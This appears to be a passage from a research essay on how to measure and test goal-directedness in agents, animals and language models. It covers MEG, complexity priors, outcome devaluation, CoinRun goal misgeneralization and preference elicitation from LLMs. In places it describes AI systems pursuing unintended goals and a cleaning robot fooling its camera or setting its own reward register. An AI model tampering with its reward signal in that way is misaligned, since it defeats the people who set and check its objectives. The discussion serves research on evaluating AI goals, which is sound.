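| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal region is larger, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. But the agent still heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does, and with four squares it scores almost twice as high. An observer who trusts the highest score will conclude that the agent wants only the near squares, and may wrongly expect it to give up if someone blocks them.

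In the first row, a perfect search would have found a score of at least 37.8, because the true reward is itself a utility function on squares. The experiment represented the utility function with a small neural network, whose training can get stuck, so the last column gives only lower bounds.

In another experiment, the agent took random actions some of the time. When it did so 10% of the time, the true reward scored only 2.4, while a utility function found by the search scored 26.1. This is probably because a noisy optimizer makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to step toward the cliff as in any other wrong direction. If so, the score partly measures whether the agent makes the kind of mistakes that MEG assumes.

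### Leaving out actions

Excluding the system's actions from the target variables keeps Shah's utility function out of MEG only if no other variable records those actions. Excluding the actions also makes the score misleading when the system's goal is about its own actions, as with a robot that wants to be the one that sweeps the floor.

MEG also depends on an assumption about beliefs. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider an observer who can attribute any beliefs about the environment to a system, along with a goal. They treat the system as an agent that maximizes the probability of some success event happening at least once, and prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs. In their proof, the system believes that a single departure from its policy would destroy all chance of success,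 so the goal itself doesn't have to mention actions.

MEG avoids this result by using the real environment in its causal model, so an agent with mistaken beliefs can look aimless. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the grid from their language model's activations before it reasoned about each move. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been optimal on the decoded map. A score based only on the real grid counts those moves against the model. Using the decoded map is safer than letting the observer choose the beliefs freely, because the map comes from evidence other than the moves it is used to explain.

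### Penalizing complicated goals

The alternative is to allow utility functions on whole histories, actions included, but to give complicated ones a low prior probability. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a system. A *device* is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an *agent* is a utility function that the system optimizes with occasional errors. If $\ell(u)$ is the length in bits of the description of $u$, and $\pi_u$ is the policy of an agent with that utility function, the agent hypothesis gives the observed actions a probability of

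$$M_{\text{agent}} = \sum_u 2^{-\ell(u)}\,\pi_u(\text{actions} \mid \text{observations}).$$

A similar sum over rules gives $M_{\text{device}}$. With equal prior odds, the probability that the system is an agent is $M_{\text{agent}}/(M_{\text{agent}} + M_{\text{device}})$.

For a thermostat, a description of the device and a description of its goal are about equally short. Describing the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, but the goal description, "it wants to win at Go", is short. Shah's utility function is about as long as the policy itself, so using it doesn't shorten the description.

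This approach depends on the language of the descriptions. A program that plans is also a device, so adding a planner to the description of an agent's goal gives a description of a device. If the planner takes $c$ bits, then $M_{\text{device}} \ge 2^{-c} M_{\text{agent}}$, and the odds in favor of "agent" can never exceed $2^c$. This limit hardly matters in a language where planning takes 1,000 bits, but if the language has a built-in planning command that takes only 3 bits, the odds can never exceed 8 to 1, however long the observer watches.

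Orseau and colleagues consider also penalizing devices for computing time. Everything might then look like an agent, because agents would not be penalized for the time they spend planning. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on utility functions, from $2^{-\ell(u)}$ to $2^{-2\ell(u)}$, but they do not explain why the factor should be exactly two.

The choice of language matters little for predicting a long sequence, because a different language adds only a limited number of errors. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that this guarantee does not extend to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. For any computable policy, some language makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it expects a reasonable reward from doing so. That language makes it very easy to describe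 a world in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever, much like the belief in McGregor and colleagues' theorem.

We could try to exclude such languages by requiring a short translation into some standard one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that we would then have to choose the standard.

Orseau and colleagues didn't use a complexity penalty in their experiments. Their agents could have only four goals, each a balloon of a different color in a grid, and all four had equal weight. Their devices chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the square ahead. The table gives the negative log probability of several paths under each hypothesis, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

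| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

These verdicts match what most people would say, except for the path with two balloons. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals along the way, the agent score for that path fell from 92.1 to 30.3, which changed its classification from clearly a device to clearly an agent. The experiments avoided vacuity by restricting the domain, as MEG does, with only balloons on the list of goals.

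*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a definition by Vanessa Kosoy that uses complexity differently. It requires a utility function that is much simpler than any policy that scores at least as well on it as the observed policy does. Shah's utility function fails this test because the policy it was built from is about as simple as the function. Xu and Rivera count a reward as simple if it is sparse, meaning that it is zero in most states or transitions. Sparsity depends on how the observer divides the world into states. A reward for being in the kitchen is sparse if the kitchen is one state, but less so if each of its hundred floor tiles is a separate state.

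### The absent cheese and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize MEG using variations on the mouse example. In the first, they remove the cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random is optimal. They argue that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is 0 when the decisions can't affect what the utility depends on. All policies then achieve the same utility, so the only policy in step 4 is the random one, which predicts no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the missing cheese. This is true only in the sense that none of them provides any evidence of a goal. The result is more troubling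 if the mouse wrongly believes there is cheese in a corner and keeps running there. Most people would say it is looking for cheese, but its MEG with respect to getting cheese is still 0.

The next example replaces the mouse with a stone that is assumed to want cheese. The stone has only one option, so its highest possible score is $\log 1 = 0$.

In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the zero-score result applies depends on how we draw the model. If an arrow runs from the mouse's move to its fate, the result's condition, as written, is not met. But the score is still 0, because all policies achieve the same utility. It can rise only if the target includes more than the mouse's fate, such as the side from which it falls in. A mouse that always goes left then scores 0.69 for falling in from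 the left, again because the target is different.

### Goals that differ only in detail

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. This criticism is more serious, and a theorem about MEG strengthens it. Adding detail to the description of the outcome can never lower the MEG score, because the detailed description determines the coarser one.

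Suppose there is cheddar on the left, mozzarella on the right and nothing straight ahead. A mouse that always takes the cheddar scores 0.41 if the target is whether it gets cheese, and 1.10 if the target is which cheese it gets. A mouse that takes each kind half the time scores 0.41 for both targets. An observer could follow the rule of adding a detail to the goal only when it raises the score, and would then conclude that the first mouse wants cheddar and the second wants cheese. But the first mouse may want any cheese and turn left out of habit, in which case the rule would repeat the CliffWorld mistake. The observer can't tell whether the mouse wants cheddar or is turning left out of habit while the cheddar is always on the left.

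In the last variation, two mice watch each other while going for the same cheese. Each mouse's decision depends on the other's, so the causal model contains a loop, which MEG doesn't allow. Tools from game theory can handle such loops, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If the mice react to each other with a short delay, an observer can avoid the loop by dividing time into steps and treating the second mouse's policy as part of the first mouse's environment. The score then describes the first mouse's behavior only while the second mouse's policy stays the same.

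### Looking for goals inside the network

The critique also applies to attempts to detect goal-directedness from a system's internals. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on math problems. Some versions learned from every token, and others from only one random token per sequence, which was meant to resemble a sparse reward. A classifier trained on the models' activations distinguished the two groups. It also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of problems, and it placed models that had learned from ten tokens between the two groups.

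Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks and gave the networks' raw weights to a separate classifier. It did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned.

That result is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera because they used activations rather than weights. In a network with hidden units, renumbering those units rearranges the weights without changing what the network does, so a classifier can fail on raw weights even when the networks' tasks are obvious from their behavior. A better objection is that the Llama classifier detects how a model was trained, and nobody has shown that a model trained on one token per sequence is more goal-directed than one trained on all tokens. Xu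 and Rivera acknowledge that they have no agreed ground truth to check against.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may not be fully represented inside the agent. For example, a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow. A probe would then detect "yellow", and whether the mouse is after cheese would depend partly on what is yellow in its surroundings.

### Is the score objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score describes only how well a system fits a particular model. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that deciding whether a thermostat is an agent requires arbitrary choices about where it ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables to use, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as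 adapting.

The calculations above support the claim that scores depend on such choices, but not that they are a matter of opinion. Two observers who agree on the causal model, the decisions and the targets will get the same number. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for getting the cheese, even if an observer would like to see it as hungry. Some choices are also better than others. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain, and a description that fits the mouse in one grid can fail in another. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measures may be useful in suitable settings, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

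They would rather watch AI systems in realistic simulations with many agents, without attributing goals to the systems. This avoids choosing target variables in advance, but someone still has to decide which differences between the simulation and the real world matter. They also admit that a simulation may stop being relevant as people find new uses for AI systems.

Their conclusion does hold for a single number meant to measure how goal-directed a system is in absolute terms. The highest possible MEG grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each. A score of 0.69 is the maximum for a mouse with two options but less than two-thirds of the maximum for a robot with three. The robot's maximum would also change if the observer counted slow and fast sweeping as separate actions.

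## Which experiments tell the candidate domains apart?

If an observer can't tell whether a mouse wants the cheddar or just turns left, they can move the cheddar to the right. The same method works for the cleaning robot. On an ordinary morning, all four candidate goals would lead it to sweep, so the observer has to create situations in which they would lead to different actions.

Suppose that sweeping costs the robot some battery power, that putting a photograph over the lens or writing to the register costs very little, and that the robot knows what each of these would do. The four goals then make these predictions:

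| Situation | Wants a clean room | Wants a clean image | Wants to have swept | Wants a high register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is dirty, and someone offers a photograph of a clean floor for the camera | sweeps | uses the photograph | sweeps | uses the photograph |
| Someone else has already cleaned the room | waits | waits | sweeps anyway | waits |
| The floor is dirty, and the robot can set its register directly | sweeps | sweeps | sweeps | sets the register |

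No single situation separates all four goals, but two tests are enough if the observer chooses the second after seeing the result of the first. If the robot uses the photograph in the first test, it wants either a clean image or a high register, and giving it access to the register will show which. If it sweeps, it wants either a clean room or to have swept, and cleaning the room before it starts will show which.

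The robot may also want several of these things at once. If it cares a lot about the floor and a little about its register, it will behave as in the first column, because sweeping satisfies both preferences. To detect the weaker preference, the observer has to make the stronger one harder to satisfy. If cleaning the floor would drain the whole battery, this robot might set its register instead, while a robot that cares only about the floor would leave the register alone.

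Changing an agent's beliefs can work as well as changing its surroundings. Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs to create a conflict between its grader and its users.

### Outcome devaluation

A robot that runs the same routine every morning, regardless of the outcome, would sweep in all three situations and look as if it wanted to be the one that swept the floor. Psychologists have a similar problem with a rat that presses a lever that delivers food. It may press because it wants the food or out of habit.

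Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two by making rats averse to a food after training. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for one food and received another for free. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and the other an aversion to the free food, using injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, according to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. When both groups got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

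No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't learn on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is nasty. Illness alone can't explain the difference between the groups, because both had acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong.

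The result counts against the idea that the rats pressed the lever out of habit or simply because they liked pressing it. It doesn't show whether they had wanted the food itself, its taste or its effect on their bodies, because the illness made all three less appealing at once.

With enough practice, pressing a lever can become a habit. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026), mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group practiced for two days on the final schedule and the other for seven. Before each test, the mice could drink as much as they liked of either the flavor they had worked for or the other one. The briefly trained mice pressed less when they had just filled up on the flavor they had worked for, but the overtrained mice pressed about equally often in both cases. In another test, a drink arrived every 20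 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks.

The overtrained mice may still have come to like pressing levers. One way to test this would be to hide the lever and see whether they look for it. Similarly, a robot that wants to have swept should look for another broom when its usual one is missing, whereas a robot following a fixed routine would just fail.

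An animal can also look indifferent to an outcome because it hasn't discovered that the outcome has lost its value. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Rats that became ill immediately afterwards performed the second action less often the next day than rats that became ill six hours later, but they performed the first action just as often. In a second experiment, the first action also declined if the rats had tasted the sugar water again before the test. An observer who recorded only the first action, in rats that hadn't tasted the sugar water again, would have wrongly concluded that it no longer influenced their behavior.

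The experiment is harder to run on people. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect of overtraining as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans. But Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, cite three studies that failed to reproduce the best-known human result. In those studies, participants ate one snack until they were full, but many kept pressing the key that earned it. Some researchers took this as a sign of habit, though Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that the participants may have wanted to take the snack home or been bored.

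In one version of the experiment, one of two rewards later turned into a loss of money, which leaves less room for such motives. Of 107 participants, 71 clearly cut back on the key that now cost them money. The other 36 cut back less and rated the reward that had become a loss as more pleasant than the 71 did, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood the change. Three days of training produced no more habit than one day did.

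Before concluding that a robot sweeps out of habit, an observer needs separate evidence that the robot no longer values a clean floor. Telling the robot that builders will tear up the floor at noon isn't enough, because it may not believe this or may want the floor clean until then.

### The test for the controlled variable

William Powers, whose perceptual control theory dates to the 1950s and 1960s, proposed disturbing the outcome without changing its value to the individual. *To Mix or Not To Mix?* describes the steps. The observer guesses which variable an individual is trying to keep steady, then pushes that variable away from its current level. If the individual cancels the push, the observer keeps the guess. Otherwise, the observer makes a new one.

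Powers's favorite kind of example shows why the push is necessary. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) filmed a volunteer and a demonstrator at a whiteboard, each holding a pen inside one loop of a knotted rubber band. The volunteer had secret instructions to keep the knot over a dot. If the two loops stretch equally, the knot sits halfway between the pens. When the demonstrator moves 10 centimeters to the right, the knot moves 5 centimeters to the right unless the volunteer moves 10 centimeters to the left. The volunteer's pen therefore traced a large, complicated figure, while the knot, which was all the volunteer cared about, hardly moved.

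Willett and colleagues asked viewers what the volunteer was trying to do. None of about 100 viewers in the first study answered correctly, and many thought the volunteer was drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In a second study, 13% of people who hadn't seen the demonstration before gave the right answer. Telling viewers to watch the knot barely helped: 5 of 40 succeeded, compared with 4 of 39 who had to watch the pen. Watching the right variable isn't enough if the viewer doesn't consider where it would have gone without the volunteer.

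Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025), in *Living Control Systems*, tried the test on honey bees. They trained 14 bees to land on an orange disc with sugar water on it, then used a fan to blow them off course from the front or either side. Thirteen bees landed in every trial, with or without wind, though they varied in how they approached the disc. The other bee landed in still air but never when the fan was on. By the rule of the test, this bee wasn't trying to reach the sugar, but it may have been unable to reach it in the wind.

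The wind showed that the bees were trying to get to that spot, but not whether they were after the sugar or the orange disc, because it pushed them away from both. A disturbance can separate two candidate goals only if it affects one and not the other. For the cleaning robot, someone could cover the lens with a photograph and then tip dirt onto the floor. If the robot hears the dirt fall and sweeps it up, it cares about more than the image. Perceptual control theory holds that organisms always control their perceptions, but an observer can use the test without accepting this.

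### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test of this kind on a trained AI system used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level full of obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural-network agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that in new conditions an agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded.

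The result refuted "wants the coin" but left several other possible goals, such as reaching the wall at the end of the level. To test that one, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it kept going right. Yet the part of the network that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so an observer who inferred the goal from those estimates would have wrongly concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

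In a similar test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned to look for the color.

Even "move right" could be a preference about places or about actions. The agent might want to be at the right-hand end, or it might press the button for "right" whenever it can. Swapping the buttons would distinguish the two preferences in an agent that could learn about the swap. This network had stopped learning before the test, so it would probably have run into things.

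Later experiments clarified what the agent had learned and how to change it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The coin is often on the way, so an agent can get it without seeking it, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A second agent, ACE, kept learning in the new levels and came to seek the coin without receiving any information about rewards.

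More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if it had been placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent seek it wherever it was. Like ordinary mornings in the office, the original experiment's training levels contained nothing that distinguished one goal from another.

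### An observer who designs the environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) analyzed how much an observer could learn about an agent's reward by choosing the environments freely. They assume that the agent always acts optimally, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the observer sees its complete policy in each environment.

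Suppose there are 16 rooms and the robot has two buttons. The observer first arranges the rooms in pairs, so that in each room one button keeps the robot there and the other takes it to the partner room. The robot's choices show which room in each pair it likes at least as much as the other. One experiment covers all eight pairs, so the observer can find a best room in four experiments and a worst one in another four. We can set their values at 1 and 0.

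In each remaining room, one button now keeps the robot there for good. The other takes it to the best room with probability $p$ and to the worst room otherwise, and it stays wherever it ends up. The robot prefers to stay in a room of value $R$ if

$$R > p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p.$$

If the system stays when $p = 0.5$, the observer tries $p = 0.75$. If the system then takes the gamble, the room is worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Seven such experiments, each covering all the remaining rooms at once, narrow every value to a range of less than 0.01. The total is 15 experiments, and doubling the number of rooms adds only two. These gambles use doors and buttons to implement the lotteries of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

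The experiments determine the reward up to its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects behavior in any environment. As usual, indifference between all rooms would fit the same choices, so the theorem covers only agents that aren't indifferent. Cao and colleagues needed only two environments, but their agent's noisy choices also revealed how strong its preferences were.

Amin and Singh think it unrealistic that an observer could change the environment at will, so they also considered one who can only put up walls in a grid. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to square $x$. It may also like square $y$, which lies on the way. By moving the walls, the observer might learn that the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, which limits how much more it can like $x$. Their method picks each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward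 functions as possible. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some square's reward by more than 5, when the highest reward was 10.

Arghal and colleagues doubted that the theorem's conditions hold for language models. Several of them fail:

- **The reward depends only on the state.** A language model's input includes the conversation so far. If we count that input as the state, each state is effectively a history, and the observer can't put the model back into the same state by another route.
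- **The agent knows how each new environment works.** A language model has to work this out from text, and it may suspect a test. Bellot and colleagues showed that even an agent with a known goal can be unpredictable when the observer doesn't know what it expects to happen.
- **The agent makes no mistakes.** In a grid world with a useless key, the model that Arghal and colleagues tested picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward it. The theorem would treat this as a taste for keys, although the model may have assumed that a key must open something.
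- **The agent wants the same thing in every environment.** Testers usually change a model's environment by changing its prompt, which can also give it a different goal.
- **The observer sees the complete policy.** Testers see a limited number of samples, and only from the prompts they thought of trying.

### Fixing the domain before the test

Each of the three situations in the robot's table allows two responses, so there are eight possible patterns of behavior. Four match a column, and the other four fit none of the goals in the table. For example, a robot might sweep instead of using the photograph but set its register as soon as it can. The observer would then know that something is missing from the list of goals or from the assumptions about costs and beliefs.

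An observer who allows any preference over histories will never learn this, because some such preference fits each of the eight patterns. If the robot uses the photograph, for example, the observer can say that it wants clean floors except on mornings when someone offers it a photograph. More tests don't help, because ten tests with two possible responses each have 1,024 possible patterns, and preferences over histories can fit all of them. Four goals that each predict a definite response to every test can fit at most four of those patterns. If one of these goals predicts all ten responses correctly, that is strong evidence for it, but only if the observer listed the four goals before seeing the results.

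The observer may still revise the list afterward. Langosco and colleagues considered whether their agent was heading for the wall, and they tested that explanation in new levels where it could have turned out to be right. Powers's test also allows a new guess after each failure, but each new guess needs a new disturbance, because the behavior that suggested the guess can't also confirm it.

A domain fixed in advance can be the wrong one. Suppose a robot likes pressing its second button and doesn't care about rooms. In Amin and Singh's first eight experiments, it would always move to the partner room, so the observer would pick the best and worst rooms arbitrarily. If the second button keeps the robot in place in the later experiments, the robot would never take a gamble. The observer would then conclude that one room is bad and the other fifteen are almost equally good. Swapping the buttons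 and repeating the experiments would expose the mistake, but an observer who is sure that only rooms matter has no reason to try it.

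## What have tests on language models shown?

In most tests of what language models want, the researcher shows the model two sentences and asks which it prefers. The model usually gets neither of the things the sentences describe, whereas a robot choosing between a broom and a photograph ends up with one of them.

### Choices between described outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. They asked each model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. The test therefore assumed that preferences range over world states, and the wording of the prompt included that assumption.

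They generally asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. They then assumed that the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one answer to the next around an average $\mu(x)$, with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The probability $P$ of choosing $x$ over $y$ then depends on the gap between the two averages, $d = \mu(x) - \mu(y)$, and on the combined spread $s$, whose square is the sum of the two variances:

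$$P = \Phi(d/s).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit uses only a thousand numbers to describe 124,750 possible pairs, so it could easily have failed. It improved steadily as the language models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random once for each pair and kept to that choice.

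Mazeika and colleagues also offered models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, a lottery's utility was closer to the average utility of its prizes. This is a real test because the prizes' utilities came from separate choices, so the lottery's utility could have fallen outside their range. In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

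These results are strong evidence that the answers aren't random, but weaker evidence that the models want anything. If you ask a model which of two words comes first in the dictionary, its answers will contain no cycles and a utility function will fit them perfectly, but the model doesn't want words to begin with A. Dictionary order wouldn't pass the lottery test, but a model that estimated how highly a sensible person would rate each outcome could pass all of these tests without caring whether any of the outcomes happened.

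The most widely discussed numbers are exchange rates between lives. For each country $X$, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$ to the utility of saving $N$ people, and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A weak preference can produce a large ratio in this calculation. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$, and $a$ is small for a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives. With $a = 0.1$, a difference of only 0.23 between the $b$'s gives a rate of ten to one. If the combined spread in the formula for $P$ is 1, that model would choose to save one person from the favored country over one person from the other only 59% of the time.

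### A neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, offered GPT-4o choices between saving a person from one country and a person from another, using the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favored some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a midpoint labeled "No preference", it chose the midpoint every time.

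Khan and colleagues conclude that the inequality may be an artifact of forcing a choice. I think their result is ambiguous. They presented each pair in both orders, so an indifferent model should not keep favoring the same countries when it has to choose. The model may have a weak preference that it doesn't express when a more acceptable, neutral answer is available. They also compared only one life with one life. A better test would offer a choice between one person from a favored country and five from another, and keep the neutral option. A model that values all lives equally should choose the five, so choosing the one or stating no preference would count against equal valuation.

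Other changes in format also affect models' answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved the responses by more than a standard deviation of the differences between countries. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) also criticize forced choices between two options for mixing genuine preferences with other influences.

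Mazeika and colleagues had checked for some of these problems. GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors or relabeled the options. None of these checks gave the model a new answer to choose from, so both sets of results can be correct.

### The world, the text or the answer?

A model that answers "A" might prefer the state of the world that option A describes, the wording of option A, or the letter A. Swapping the order of the options tests for a preference about the letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000.

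When a model picks A regardless of which option is labeled A, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as its way of expressing indifference. They support this by showing that the utilities fit much better when choices are averaged over both orders. But a slight bias toward the letter A would also decide close choices this way, and averaging would remove that bias too. So the pattern shows that the model values the two options similarly, but not that it picks A to express this.

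Translating the sentences tests whether a model's preferences are about wording. If the model only preferred certain English phrases, its ranking should have changed in Arabic or Korean. The ranking mostly stayed the same, so it seems to depend on what the sentences describe. The model may still be judging those outcomes rather than desiring them, as a historian can rank disasters by how bad they were. To find out, researchers have to give the model a chance to affect the outcome.

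### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven models. They first repeated the forced choices for four kinds of outcome: saving lives of people of different religions, of people of different nationalities, and of different animal species, and enacting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the offer.

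| Difference between the two prompts | Entries from the first prompt that won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard, against none | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against none | 40.5% |

If the models had wanted the outcomes they ranked highly, the figure in the first row should have been clearly above 50%, but it wasn't for any model on any task. The second row shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognize it. The low-ranked offers usually involved saving lives too, so a model that cared about all lives might have tried equally hard for both. But the models also did no better work when offered an outcome than when the prompt mentioned none, even when the offer was to save a thousand human lives.

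The models may not have believed that the sponsor was real. The last row shows that they took some notice of the outcome, but training to avoid harmful subjects could explain the worse entries even if the models thought the competition was fictional. The experiment therefore counts against the combined claim that the models wanted these outcomes and believed that better work would help bring them about.

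Models' preferences predict some kinds of behavior better than others. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Zhou, Ackerman, Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving advice is close to answering a question about which option is better, so a model could do both by making the same judgment.

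In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers measured persistence by having models send money to various recipients and counting how often they tried. Attempts correlated with how much a model said it liked the recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leaves most of the variation between recipients unexplained. Claude and Gemini tried most often when they could choose the recipient, even though the researchers also assigned them those same recipients. A preference about who receives the money doesn't explain that difference. Who chose the recipient also seems to matter, and that is a fact about the history.

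A model may also act on a preference only because it has just stated it. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that models' reports about themselves can predict their behavior later in the same conversation, but often don't predict it in a separate one. Within the same conversation, the model can read its earlier answer and stay consistent with it.

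### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The preferences tested this way are about the model's own activity, so they are closer to wanting to have swept a room than to wanting the room to be clean.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At the same output length, models tended to choose the shorter version more often for the tedious tasks, and the gap was wider in more capable models. A preference for writing less can't explain this gap by itself, because it would apply equally to both kinds of task.

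Wang and colleagues call this *tedium aversion*. Another explanation is that models avoid tasks in which they are likely to make a mistake. One misplaced word makes an alphabetical list of 160 items wrong, whereas an extra metaphor can't make the other metaphors wrong. A tedious task with almost no chance of error, such as copying out a sentence many times, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

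In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Almost all of them preferred questions that the researchers had reconstructed from what models wrote when free to write anything. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for descriptions of outcomes. Wang and colleagues handled the preference for a letter differently, by including a term for position in the fitted model. This term was large for several language models.

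Making a model do the task it chooses gives the choice a consequence, but that makes the answer more trustworthy only if the model cares about the consequence, as a person stuck with a dull job would. Wang and colleagues avoid this issue by using "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose, whatever its cause. In that sense, their results are good evidence of preferences. They don't establish that the model would make an effort to get the task it prefers, which a researcher could test by making that task available only after some extra work.

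### How hard does a model try?

Someone who gives a model a goal may want to know how strongly it pursues that goal. Poor results alone can't show this, because the model may be trying hard and lack the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{m - r}{c - r}.$$

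Here $m$ is the model's average success at the task, $r$ is the average success of random actions, and $c$ is the best average that the model's abilities allow. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than random actions.

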